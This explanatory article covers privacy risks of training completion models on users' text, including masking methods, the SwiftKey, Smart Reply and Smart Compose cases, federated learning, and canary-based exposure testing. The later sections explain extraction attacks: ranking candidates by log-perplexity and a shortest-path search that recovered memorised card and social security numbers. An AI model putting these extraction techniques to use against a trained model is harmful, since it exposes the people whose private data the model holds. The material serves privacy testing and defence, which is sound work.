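# Privacy risks of training text-completion models on user data, and what masking sensitive fields prevents

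## How completion models learn from text, and what masking changes

A text-completion model is a language model that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Such models suggest words on phone keyboards, finish sentences in email editors, fill in lines of code and write chatbot replies. Developers often train them on text that people typed for other purposes, such as messages, emails, support requests and source code. Some of that text contains names, card numbers, passwords or medical details, and a trained model can reproduce pieces of it for a stranger. A common precaution is masking, or scrubbing, in which software finds sensitive fields and replaces them with placeholders before training begins.

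Consider an invented email of the kind that a completion model for business mail might have in its training text:

> Hi Tom, this is Maria Keller. Please charge the deposit to my card, 4539 7206 1185 3942. I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday and may be slow to reply. Maria Keller

### Why training favours storing a number

A model handles text as tokens, which are characters, words or parts of words. It gives each possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Mary had a little", after which a model should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, because the sentence needs a noun at that point.

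Most of what a model learns this way is general. Spelling, grammar and the usual ways of closing an email recur in millions of documents, so learning them improves predictions everywhere. But no rule of English or of card numbering produces the digits in the middle of Maria Keller's card number, so a model that knows only general patterns has at best a one in ten chance of predicting each digit. It can do better on this email only by memorising the digits. Training encourages this. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the theoretical optimum of the training goal is a model that has memorised which token follows every prefix in the training set.

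Log-perplexity puts a number on this. It is the sum, over the tokens of a text, of the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in its place:

log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁) − log₂ Pr(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ Pr(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The result is in bits, and a lower figure means the text is more likely. For example, the digits 2, 0 and 6 from the card number, each one token, follow the words "my card, 4539 7". A model that was not trained on the number gives each digit a probability of 1/10. That is 3.32 bits per digit and 9.97 bits in total, or one chance in 1,000. If training on the email raises the probability to 1/4 for the 2 and to 1/2 for each of the 0 and the 6, the total falls to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, or one chance in 16.

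Neither figure means much alone, because ordinary English scores lower than random strings in any decent model. What counts is the comparison with equally plausible alternatives. If the digits 318 in the same position still cost about ten bits, while 206 costs four, the model has retained something about this particular email. (Exposure, a test score that comes up often in this field, builds on the same comparison.)

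Models usually have enough capacity to store such details. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A sixteen-digit number holds at most 53 bits, the capacity of about fifteen parameters, and the smallest model tested had about 80,000. On real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full, after which general patterns displaced details of single samples. More training data therefore lowers memorisation on average, but a model may still memorise a particular card number. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that training examples as a whole scored hardly better than unseen text, although the model had memorised certain unusual ones.

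Better training may not eliminate memorization entirely. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) constructs prediction problems in which every reasonably accurate model must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. These mathematical constructions show that accuracy sometimes requires memorization, but nobody has shown that an email assistant must memorize card numbers to work well.

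### When a correct completion is not memorisation

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines memorisation as a model retaining information tied to specific training examples and not just general patterns. Output alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce a correct answer it never saw in training. Morris and colleagues note that a model may add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before. Similarly, a model may guess a name from the surrounding text. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that greets someone whose name is masked and then praises the homepage johndoe.com, which hints at the name.

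In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hints matter. They gave models text in 32 languages that preceded real email addresses and phone numbers in a public web corpus, and checked whether the models produced the correct address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced the right email address in about 1 per cent of attempts. The overlap between the address and the preceding text averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model succeeded, and 0.50 when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers controlled for these hints, the recovery rate fell to almost zero.

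That result is a good reason to distrust leak counts that don't account for hints. It is harder to apply to a model that a company trains in several passes over a small set of its customers' mail, because the tested models had learned from a huge public corpus. Leak counts can also err in the opposite direction, since a filter that stops a model from repeating training text word for word may leave the information recoverable in other wording.

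### How one user's text reaches another

A keyboard or email service commonly runs one model for many users. Training combines their text into a single set of parameters, without marking who wrote what or who may read it. *The Secret Sharer* gives an example in which User A has written "My social security number is" followed by the number, and User B later types the same opening words. The model bases its suggestion on those words, so if A's number has become the most likely continuation, B will see it.

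A model can output memorised text even when the person using it isn't trying to extract any. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training passage among 1,000 ordinary sample texts that OpenAI had published from its model GPT-3. Revealing a detail can also do harm when the detail is already public. Someone who puts a phone number online as the contact for a software project may still object when a chatbot gives it out in an unrelated conversation.

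### Identifiers, combinations and secrets

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, mobile number, home address or bank account, is enough to identify a person. Quasi-identifiers identify a person only in combination. For example, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87 per cent of the US population. The list of possible quasi-identifiers is open-ended and includes a person's employer, hospital visits, journeys and criminal record.

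Health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation form another group, called confidential attributes. Outsiders seldom know them, so they seldom help identify anyone, but disclosing them can hurt a person who has been identified by other means. In the email, "Maria Keller" is a direct identifier, "Leeds" and "Monday" could serve as quasi-identifiers, and "chemotherapy" is the confidential attribute.

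A secret is a string that causes harm when revealed, whether or not it names anyone. Examples include passwords, access keys and card numbers, though a card number also points to one account holder. Secrets are easier to detect automatically than life stories because many follow a fixed format.

### The same email under three kinds of masking

Suppose that a detector looks for names and card numbers and finds all of them. With a plain placeholder the email becomes:

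> Hi [MASK], this is [MASK]. Please charge the deposit to my card, [MASK]. I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday and may be slow to reply. [MASK]

Masking has removed the names and the number. A reader can't tell from the placeholders which of them stand for the same person, but can guess that the one at the end is the sender's signature. The word "card" still makes it clear that a card number followed, and the treatment, the town and the day remain in full. Lukas and colleagues used this form of masking in their experiments because it gives the most privacy of the usual forms, though it makes the text somewhat less useful.

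Deleting sensitive fields would hide the same values as masking them, but it would damage the grammar. *PrivacyMind* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about a named man who visits a medical centre for haemophilia treatment. Deletion leaves the sentence without a subject, and training on many such sentences can teach a model to write incoherently. A placeholder keeps the sentence whole, but the diagnosis stays readable with either method.

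Typed tags say what kind of field stood there:

> Hi [NAME], this is [NAME]. Please charge the deposit to my card, [CARD NUMBER]. I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday and may be slow to reply. [NAME]

Typed tags hide the same values but keep their categories, so a model can still learn that a greeting takes a name and a payment request takes a number. *Dolma* (2024), an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, uses typed tags for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses on web pages with up to five such items, and excludes pages with six or more. OpenAI's model card for its masking tool Privacy Filter (2026) lists eight categories, including private persons, account numbers and secrets. Users can also replace all eight with one plain label. None of the eight covers health, so there is no tag for "chemotherapy".

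Masking can teach a completion model to produce the placeholders themselves. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text, and in masked text that token is often a placeholder, so an email assistant may start suggesting "[NAME]" to its users. *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) sets out to test whether models trained on redacted hospital notes learn the redaction marks. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) describes one remedy, in which developers replace the identifier with a filler token and leave that token out of the loss calculation, so the model isn't trained to predict it.

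Consistent pseudonyms avoid the marks altogether. Each real value gets a false one, and the same false one every time:

> Hi Peter, this is Anna Novak. Please charge the deposit to my card, 4716 0352 9948 1207. I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday and may be slow to reply. Anna Novak

When the same false name replaces a real one throughout an email, the text reads naturally and still shows that the sender and the signatory are one person. That link helps with training but creates a privacy risk. If "Anna Novak" replaces Maria Keller in two hundred emails, someone who collects the facts attached to the false name may work out the real one. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, limits this risk by drawing up a new list of false names for each sample, so that the names do not link one sample to another.

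Other systems keep the pseudonym constant across the whole collection. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, replaced network addresses and machine names in security records with codes generated from a secret key. A model might memorise the code instead of the original, which would create a new target. To test for both kinds of memorisation, they planted ten copies each of 20 made-up identifiers and trained four small models on the records. Exposure of the originals was 40 to 61 per cent lower than with training on unmasked records, and exposure of the codes stayed close to chance. In some models the originals still scored above chance, although the models had trained only on the codes, probably because some of the planted values were likelier guesses than the alternatives.

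All these forms of masking depend on the detector finding every mention. Pilán and colleagues count a person as protected only if all references to that person in a document are masked, including variants such as a surname with a title. If the software masks "Maria Keller" in the first line of the email but misses the signature, her name is still in the training text.

### Four attacks on the trained model

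In *extraction*, the attacker does not have the email and gets the model to output Maria Keller's name or card number. In *reconstruction*, the attacker has the email with her name masked and uses the model to recover the name from the surrounding text. In an *inference attack*, the attacker also has a list of candidates, such as ten patients of a clinic in Leeds, and uses the model to pick the right one. In *membership inference*, the attacker has the complete email and uses the model to decide whether it was in the training data.

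Membership inference usually reveals the least, but membership can itself be sensitive, for example when the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes. NIST's terms differ slightly from those above. It uses "data reconstruction" for the recovery of private records in general, and "attribute inference" for working out a sensitive attribute from partial knowledge of the rest.

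Masking prevents some of these attacks better than others. If the detector found every copy of the card number, the number was never in the training text and the model cannot reproduce it. The name is harder to protect, because the detector may have missed it in someone else's email and the words around a masked name may help an attacker guess it. Membership inference remains possible even after perfect masking, because the rest of the email was in the training text.

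How much an attacker can extract also depends on what they can see. A person with a phone keyboard sees a few suggested words and has to wait for a secret to appear among them. An attacker who receives the probabilities can put each of the ten candidate names into the gap, compute the log-perplexity of the whole sentence and choose the name that gives the lowest value, even if the model would almost never write that name unprompted. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that three widely used programs for running language models, vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face Transformers, return probabilities through their standard interfaces. Someone who has the model file can also inspect its parameters.

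### Leaks that do not pass through training

Masking the training text does not protect other copies of the email. The provider may keep the original in its logs, staff may read it while reviewing conversations, and a software fault may show one customer another's history. Leaks from document search are easier to mistake for memorisation, because they also appear in the model's output. When a user asks a question, an assistant with document search adds passages from stored files to the model's input, and the model can copy from them directly. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that copied real details of past users from old support tickets into its answers. The developers masked the tickets in the search index, making 64,701 replacements across 81 per cent of them, and the assistant began to write templates with placeholders instead. When OpenAI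 announced Privacy Filter, it named training, indexing, logging and review as separate places for developers to build in protection.

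## 2016 to 2018: keyboards and email begin to complete sentences from users' writing

An early leak from a completion tool involved SwiftKey, a phone keyboard made by a London company that Microsoft bought early in 2016. A software fault of the kind just described caused the leak, but to its victims it looked like a model repeating what strangers had typed.

### SwiftKey's personal profiles and the 2016 leak

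SwiftKey predicted words with an n-gram model, essentially a table of short word sequences and their frequencies. According to Engadget's *SwiftKey's latest keyboard is powered by a neural network* (2015), the app looked up the last two words and offered the words most likely to follow. After "Meet you at the", it used only "at the" and suggested "moment", "end" and "same". To personalize its predictions, the app added each user's own words and phrases to the table and, with permission, scanned their email and social networks. SwiftKey Cloud, which Engadget's *SwiftKey Cloud syncs your keyboard profile, includes trending phrases* (2013) covered at its launch, kept a copy of this personal profile online so that the user could load it onto another phone.

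In late July 2016 some SwiftKey users began to see predictions from other people's profiles. Sophos News' *SwiftKey pulls the plug on its leaky sync* (2016) relays two cases. A Reddit user who had reinstalled the app got a stranger's email address and predictions in German, a language the user had never typed. A woman with a new phone saw two email addresses that were not hers and wrote to their owner. She typed each letter of the alphabet and sent the owner the suggestions, which included the names of the owner's friends. When she typed a zero, the keyboard suggested the number of someone the owner had recently phoned.

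SwiftKey switched off synchronisation and removed email addresses from its predictions. It said that the fault "did not pose a security issue", a line that The Register mocked in *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016). SwiftKey also said that the vast majority of users were unaffected, but gave no figure, as SecurityWeek pointed out in *Microsoft Disables SwiftKey's Cloud Sync to Prevent Data Leaks*.

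The evidence points to a synchronisation fault rather than a shared model that had memorised private text. SwiftKey blamed a bug in its syncing tools, and Griffin (2016), in *SwiftKey security scare after people using smart keyboard see other people's data*, reported that the backups seemed to have got mixed up. The woman's suggestions fit that account because they all came from one person's life. Text memorised by a shared model would more likely have come from many people. The app's design also made memorisation across users unlikely. According to The Next Web's *SwiftKey improves its Android keyboard predictions with neural networks* (2016), the main Android app relied on n-grams and the user's own phrases until September 2016. SwiftKey had offered a neural network in a separate test app since October 2015, but that version did not learn from individual users.

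A personal profile is meant to keep a friend's name or a phone number, because its owner will type them again. SwiftKey therefore protected users by keeping their profiles separate, and once that failed, everything in a profile was exposed to whoever received it. Android Authority's *Swiftkey update* (2016) reported that when synchronisation returned in August, the company deleted the email addresses, phone numbers and @-mentions that keyboards had already learned. Users had to teach them to the app again.

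Filtering what a profile learns limits the damage of such a mix-up. Microsoft now says that SwiftKey does not learn from password fields or remember long numbers such as card numbers. But the password filter works only if the app or website labels the field correctly. SwiftKey can still learn a password that someone types in a text message, or in a login form with "show password" switched on.

### Smart Reply and its fixed list of answers

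Google trained a single Smart Reply model on many people's mail, so keeping accounts apart could not be its main privacy protection. The feature appeared in November 2015 in Inbox, a separate Google app for Gmail users, and offered three short answers to an incoming message. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) described the privacy standard as "no humans reading your email". That rule restrains Google's staff but does not stop the model from passing one customer's words to another. Smart Reply relied on several technical precautions to guard against that.

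*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a training set of 238 million messages. The 153 million that had received no reply helped to train a separate network that decided whether to offer suggestions. The model that scored the replies was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. It scored each reply by the probability of the reply's words, given the incoming message. Training went through the messages ten times. Such a model can generate any sequence of words in its vocabulary, including one it has memorised.

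The first precaution was masking. Software replaced personal names, web and email addresses, phone numbers and all infrequent words with special tokens. It also cut greetings, sign-offs and any quoted or forwarded text. In Maria Keller's email from the previous section, this would remove "Hi Tom" and the signature, and it would replace the card number as an infrequent word even without a rule for card numbers. It might also replace "Keller" for the same reason. "Maria" is common in any large collection of mail, so its removal would depend on the name detector. The sentence about chemotherapy in Leeds would probably remain intact. Removing quoted text also helps because repetition makes memorisation easier, and a message that ten people quote in their replies would otherwise enter the training set eleven times. Kannan and colleagues do not report how many names or numbers the software missed.

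Smart Reply had a stronger safeguard on its output. Google collected the most frequent anonymised sentences in the mail, a few million in all, and used software to sort them by meaning. The sorting started from about 100 hand-made groups, such as ways of saying thank you, and human raters checked the sentences assigned to each group. When a message arrived, the system considered only word sequences on the approved list. Even if the LSTM had given Maria Keller's card number a high probability, Smart Reply could not have suggested it. The list would not, however, have protected the number from someone who obtained the model itself.

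The answer list came from users' own sentences, so its safety depended on the frequency threshold. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40 per cent occurred only once, and a threshold excludes all of those. Its protection for the rest depends on whether it counts messages or distinct senders, because a sentence that one person sends ten thousand times is frequent only by the first measure. Kannan and colleagues say that engineers could inspect only sentences that occurred across many users, but they don't say how many, and they describe the answer list only as the most frequent sentences. Even with a threshold based on distinct senders, the code name of an unannounced product could qualify if a whole company used it in its mail.

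The fixed list also limited what Smart Reply could suggest. It produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, with 376 distinct meanings among them. These were enough to assist with 10 per cent of replies sent from Inbox on phones. That share had risen to about 12 per cent by the time Strope and Kurzweil (2017) announced a redesigned version for Gmail in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*.

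### Smart Compose writes without a list

Google announced Smart Compose in May 2018. It suggested the rest of a sentence while the user was typing, so it could not rely on Smart Reply's strongest safeguard, a list of approved responses, because no list could cover every sentence that people begin. Its training set was also far larger. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports about 8 billion English messages, with 80 per cent used for training and the rest for testing. The production model was again an LSTM. Its input included the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's region. Some suggestions that looked specific came from this input and not from memorised training data, as when the model completed "I will work on T" with "Thursday" in reply to a message that mentioned Thursday.

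Google masked the text in much the same way as for Smart Reply and limited the English model's vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words. The model therefore could not suggest a rare surname or a sixteen-digit number written without spaces. But the limit did not prevent it from combining common words into a sentence that one patient had written, such as "I start chemotherapy in Leeds on Monday", whose words may all be on the list.

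For Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, Google used one model with a vocabulary of wordpieces, which are fragments that the model joins into words. Wordpieces let a shared vocabulary cover rare words in all four languages. They also make limiting the vocabulary less effective at protecting privacy, because a model that can assemble rare words can also assemble a rare surname. Protection then depends more on whether the masking step found the name.

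Gmail showed a suggestion only when the model's confidence, a log-probability adjusted for length, passed a threshold. This spared users many poor suggestions, but it is a weak defence against leaks because memorised passages pass the threshold easily. Output filters can help when developers know what to look for. After the model suggested "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse, Google blocked every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. A similar filter could block anything formatted like a phone number, but developers can't list in advance every private sentence in 8 billion emails.

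Wu (2018), in *Smart Compose*, wrote that Google had tested the model extensively, using the method from *The Secret Sharer*, to ensure that it memorised "only common phrases used by multiple users". This standard applies to the trained model itself and allows it to memorise a phrase if enough people use it.

Google later added a personal model for each user, which brought back SwiftKey's arrangement. It was a small n-gram model trained on the user's sent mail from the past few months, and Gmail blended it with the shared model:

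P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

In offline tests the best value of α was 0.4. If the personal model gives a colleague's surname a probability of 0.5 and the shared model gives it zero, the blend gives it 0.2, which may be enough for a suggestion. Chen and colleagues show a test account where the shared model completed the "sm" in "Will this work for sm" as "small group" and the blend completed it as "smartcompose". Useful private words can stay in a model that serves only their author, so the shared model doesn't need to learn them. Those words can still leak if the system matches a model to the wrong account, as SwiftKey's users had found.

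### Federated learning on Google's keyboard

Both Gmail features processed mail that Google already stored. A phone keyboard also handles text its maker does not store, such as messages in other companies' apps. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to train on such text without collecting it, and called it federated learning.

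McMahan and Ramage (2017), in *Federated Learning*, describe how it worked in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. A phone downloads the current shared model and trains it on text or clicks stored on the phone. It then sends back a summary of the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the changes from many phones, applies the average to the shared model and sends the new version out for another round. In the simplest form, with K phones taking part,

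new model = old model + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_K) / K

Google first tested federated learning on search suggestions in its keyboard, Gboard, which had more than a billion installs in 2018. Phones trained models only while idle, charging and on a free wireless connection. By 2019, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google had also used the method to train Gboard's next-word model.

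Federated learning removed one serious risk, since Google no longer needed a central store of typed text that staff could read or intruders could steal. McMahan and Ramage wrote that it worked "all while ensuring privacy", but the updates still carried information about the text. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) later showed that an attacker could recover typed words from the federated training of Gboard's next-word model. McMahan and Ramage had already planned to add secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined update from hundreds or thousands of phones. Gboard later adopted it, along with the formal privacy guarantees described in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023).

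The shared model can still memorise text that the server never sees, because training on each phone raises the probability of whatever its owner typed. Suppose one phone in a round of 1,000 holds the sentence "my card number is" followed by the number. Averaging shrinks that phone's contribution to a thousandth of its size but does not remove it, and the phone may take part in later rounds. For common phrases, other people's updates push the model towards other continuations, but few of those updates will counteract one particular string of digits after an unusual opening. The finished model, with anything it has memorised, then goes to every phone.

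Google also used federated learning to learn words that it had never collected. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a Gboard model that learned, character by character, words that users typed but the keyboard's dictionary lacked. Developers could sample the model to find popular new words. For such a model, the main difference between a new slang term and an unusual surname is how many people type them, and the paper acknowledges that the risk of unintended memorisation "still exists". Federated learning also makes masking harder to check, because any filter has to run on the phone and developers cannot read the text to see what it missed.

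### The belief that good generalisation was enough

Many researchers of the time thought that a model would retain individual details only if its developers overtrained it, a view that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues described in 2020 as the prevailing wisdom. An overtrained, or overfitted, model does much better on its training text than on new text. Developers check for that gap by testing the model on messages they have held back, as Google did with a fifth of its mail. If the two scores stay close, the model has presumably learned general patterns of writing rather than the contents of any one person's messages.

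Early experience with email seemed to support this. A prototype of Smart Reply answered almost anything with "I love you" because that phrase is so common in email. Its visible fault was being too general. The amount of data was also reassuring, because it far exceeded what a model could store. One version of Smart Compose that Chen and colleagues tested had about 80 million parameters. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues later measured, it could store about 36 megabytes, which is a minute fraction of the mail but enough for about five million card numbers.

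Comparing average scores would hardly reveal memorised numbers. Suppose a model trained on 6.4 billion messages had memorised 1,000 sixteen-digit numbers perfectly, saving 53 bits on each. Its average score on the training text would improve by about eight millionths of a bit per message. With a million memorised numbers, the improvement would still be less than a hundredth of a bit.

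## 2018 and 2019: testing whether a model has memorised a secret

Average scores show little about individual strings, so a test for memorisation has to examine particular strings. Carlini and colleagues developed such a test in *The Secret Sharer*, released in 2018 and presented in its final form at the 2019 USENIX Security Symposium.

*Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers added one sentence containing a random nine-digit number, the length of a US social security number, to about 5 MB of newspaper text. They then trained a small LSTM on this text to predict one character at a time. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text. It was not overtrained by the usual standard, because the researchers stopped training when its score on held-back text was at its best. Yet when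 they gave it the words "the random number is 2812", it supplied the other five digits, 65017.

The conference slides use a version of the sentence in which the number is "Nicholas's Social Security Number". They show several completions of those words, apparently from successive stages of training. The early ones are harmless, such as "disappointed in an" and "20th in the state". A later one, "2812hroke a year", contains the first four digits of the number followed by nonsense, and the last is the full number.

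In Carlini's written account, the model did not produce the inserted number, 281265017, when prompted only with "the random number is". But when the researchers computed the log-perplexity of all one billion nine-digit numbers in that position, the inserted number had the lowest, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 281265117, which differs in one digit, at 18.56 bits. That gap means the model gave the inserted number about 15 times the probability of the next. Neither number is likelier in ordinary English, so the gap must come from the added sentence. The inserted number came first in dozens of repetitions.

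### Canaries and exposure

A planted secret of this kind is called a canary. It has a fixed format with gaps, which the tester fills at random. The set of all possible fillings is R, and its size, |R|, is 10⁹ here. The tester was equally likely to draw any of these numbers, so the ones not drawn serve as a control group.

After training, the tester sorts all the candidates by log-perplexity, lowest first. The canary's position in that list is its rank. Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score by asking how much work the model saves someone who is trying to guess the secret. Without the model, a guesser needs about |R|/2 attempts on average. With it, the guesser can work down the sorted list and will reach the secret after as many attempts as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

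(|R| / 2) / rank

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1. Dropping the constant 1, for simplicity, gives the definition of exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

For a nine-digit canary, log₂|R| is 29.9, which is the highest exposure possible.

| Rank among 10⁹ candidates | Calculation | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 | 19.9 |
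| 500,000,000 (the median) | 29.9 − 28.9 | 1.0 |

A canary that the model has not memorised is equally likely to rank anywhere in the list, so it has an even chance of scoring above 1. One in eight such canaries will score above 3 by luck, and about one in a thousand will score above 10. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. A single score of 3 is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but a score of 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in a million tests.

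Jagielski (2023) observes in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that exposure can also be confusing when testers combine several canaries. For example, nine canaries with exposures of 1.0 and one with 29.9 average 3.9, which looks mild although an attacker could guess one of the ten secrets on the first attempt.

Exposure also depends only on the secret's rank, so it does not measure how probable the secret is or whether the model would ever write it unprompted. The number in the newspaper experiment had the highest possible exposure, yet the model gave other continuations of "the random number is" a higher probability.

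### Estimating exposure from a sample

Scoring every candidate is feasible for nine digits but not for much longer secrets. Exposure can be estimated from a sample because the definition has an equivalent form:

exposure = −log₂(share of candidates at least as likely as the canary)

Suppose a tester scores a million random candidates and finds 1,000 that are at least as likely as the canary. That is one in 1,000, which gives an exposure of about 10. This method works badly for the canaries that matter most, because if none of the million candidates is at least as likely as the canary, the tester learns only that its exposure is probably above about 20, and cannot tell a rank of 1 from a rank of 100.

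For those cases Carlini and colleagues fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one side stretched, to the sampled scores. They take the area under the curve beyond the canary's score as the share of candidates that would score better. In the newspaper experiment the curve closely matched the scores of all the candidates, and a statistical test on a million of them found no significant mismatch. But such a test mostly checks the bulk of the curve, and a memorised canary lies far out in the tail, so very high estimates are less certain than moderate ones.

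Estimates of exposure can also exceed the theoretical maximum. The true exposure of a nine-digit canary cannot exceed 29.9, because its rank cannot be lower than 1, but the tail of a fitted curve has no such limit. If the area under the curve beyond the canary's score is one ten-billionth, the estimate is 33.2. Testers can use the excess to distinguish a canary that barely ranked first from one that ranked first by a wide margin.

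### Finding the secret by shortest-path search

A high exposure means an attacker could find the secret by scoring every candidate and picking the one the model rates most likely. Carlini estimated that this would take a few hours on one graphics processor for nine-digit numbers, but thousands of years for sixteen-digit card numbers. *The Secret Sharer* describes a much faster method, which uses the probabilities a model also gives for incomplete strings.

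The method arranges the candidate secrets in a tree. The root is the known opening text, each branch adds one character, and each complete secret is the end of a path. A branch's length is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to that character. The lengths along a path add up to the log-perplexity of the string, so the shortest complete path gives the most likely secret. The search finds it by repeatedly extending the string with the shortest path so far.

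Take an invented three-digit code that uses only the digits 1, 2 and 3. There are 27 possible codes, and the model has memorised 231. For the opening digit it gives 1 a probability of 0.5, 2 a probability of 0.3 and 3 a probability of 0.2. After a 1, it has no preference among the three digits. After a 2, it gives 3 a probability of 15/16, and after 23 it gives 1 the same probability. The search then runs as follows, with costs in bits:

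| Step | Cheapest string so far | Its cost | Strings added, with their costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 0 | 1 (1.00), 2 (1.74), 3 (2.32) |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 11, 12 and 13 (2.58 each) |
| 3 | 2 | 1.74 | 23 (1.83), 21 and 22 (6.74 each) |
| 4 | 23 | 1.83 | 231 (1.92), 232 and 233 (6.83 each) |

The most likely string is now 231, and it is complete. Adding characters can't make a string more likely, so no unfinished string can end up more likely than 231, and the search stops. It took four requests for next-digit probabilities; exploring the whole tree would take 13. A program that always chose the most likely next digit would have started with 1 and missed the secret. For the same reason, a number can rank first out of a billion and still not appear when someone types the opening words.

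The search's advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the secret. Carlini and colleagues needed about 10⁵ queries to find a fully memorised nine-digit canary, where brute force needs 10⁹. Their newspaper experiment shows why. The model gave the canary a probability of about one in 25,000 (14.63 bits), and the search only has to extend strings more probable than that. The probabilities of all strings of the same length add up to at most 1, so no more than about 25,000 strings of any length can qualify. There are only 11,111 possible strings of zero to four digits. Adding 25,000 for each length from five to eight digits gives a limit of roughly 110,000 queries.

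The published method combines this search, known as Dijkstra's algorithm, with beam search, which keeps the queue manageable by keeping only a fixed number of unfinished strings. Carlini writes that the method recovered sixteen-digit card numbers and eight-character passwords with tens of thousands of queries.

Exposure was a good predictor of whether the search would succeed. For nine-digit canaries, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. With perfect estimates, the threshold would be 29.9, the exposure of a canary ranked first, so the estimates seem to run slightly high. The threshold also depends on the number of candidates. A sixteen-digit number has a maximum exposure of about 53, and at an exposure of 33, about a million candidates would still rank above it.

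The search assumes that the attacker knows the secret's format and the text around it, and can obtain the model's probabilities. Most deployed models of the time returned only their most likely output. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions make the algorithm ill-suited to real attacks. They designed it to confirm that secrets with high exposure can actually be recovered.

### Real secrets in the Enron emails

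Canaries are artificial, so the researchers repeated the experiment with real secrets. They used staff emails that a federal regulator had published while investigating Enron, an American energy company. Some of the emails contained social security numbers and card numbers.

The researchers removed attachments, quoted text, automatic messages and mail to the whole company. They then trained a separate character-level model on the mail of each person who had sent at least one secret. These personal collections ranged from 1.7 to 5.6 MB. The test covered ten secrets from six senders:

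| Sender | Secret | Exposure | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | card number | 52 | yes |
| B | social security number | 13 | no |
| B | social security number | 16 | no |
| C | social security number | 10 | no |
| C | social security number | 22 | no |
| D | social security number | 32 | yes |
| F | social security number | 13 | no |
| F | card number | 36 | no |
| G | card number | 29 | no |
| G | card number | 48 | yes |

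The search recovered two card numbers and one social security number, each in under an hour. Several of the other secrets were also at risk. An exposure of 22 puts C's second social security number at about rank 240 in a billion, so anyone with a way to check guesses, such as a form that accepts only the right number, could find it in a few hundred attempts. F's card number had a higher exposure, 36, but was harder to find because about 145,000 of the possible sixteen-digit strings ranked ahead of it.

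These readings are a little harder to interpret than those for canaries. Card numbers start with digits that identify the issuer and end with a check digit, so a model can assign a real card number a higher probability than a random string without having memorised it. That could account for a few bits of exposure, but hardly for 48 or 52.

The bigger limitation is that each model was trained on one person's mail, which makes it more like a SwiftKey profile than a model that many users share. If a model were trained on everyone's mail, the same card number would be a far smaller part of the training text. The Enron test therefore showed that a model can memorise naturally occurring secrets through ordinary training, but did not show how often this happens in a large shared model.

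### Why remedies for overtraining did not help

Carlini and colleagues tracked a canary's exposure during training to test whether memorisation came from overtraining, which developers could prevent by stopping in time. They trained the model on a tenth of the newspaper text, with the canary near the start, and kept the text in the same order on each pass. Exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch that contained the canary, a pattern that chance could not explain. It then drifted, often downwards, until the next pass. Exposure was 3 after one pass, which alone could be due to chance, and 8 after three.

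In another run they used only a twentieth of the text, so that the model would soon overtrain. Its score on unseen text was best after ten passes and then got worse. Exposure rose steeply, peaked at about the same point and then declined slightly, while the canary stayed at rank 1. A developer who followed the standard advice to stop at the best score on unseen text would have stopped when exposure was near its peak.

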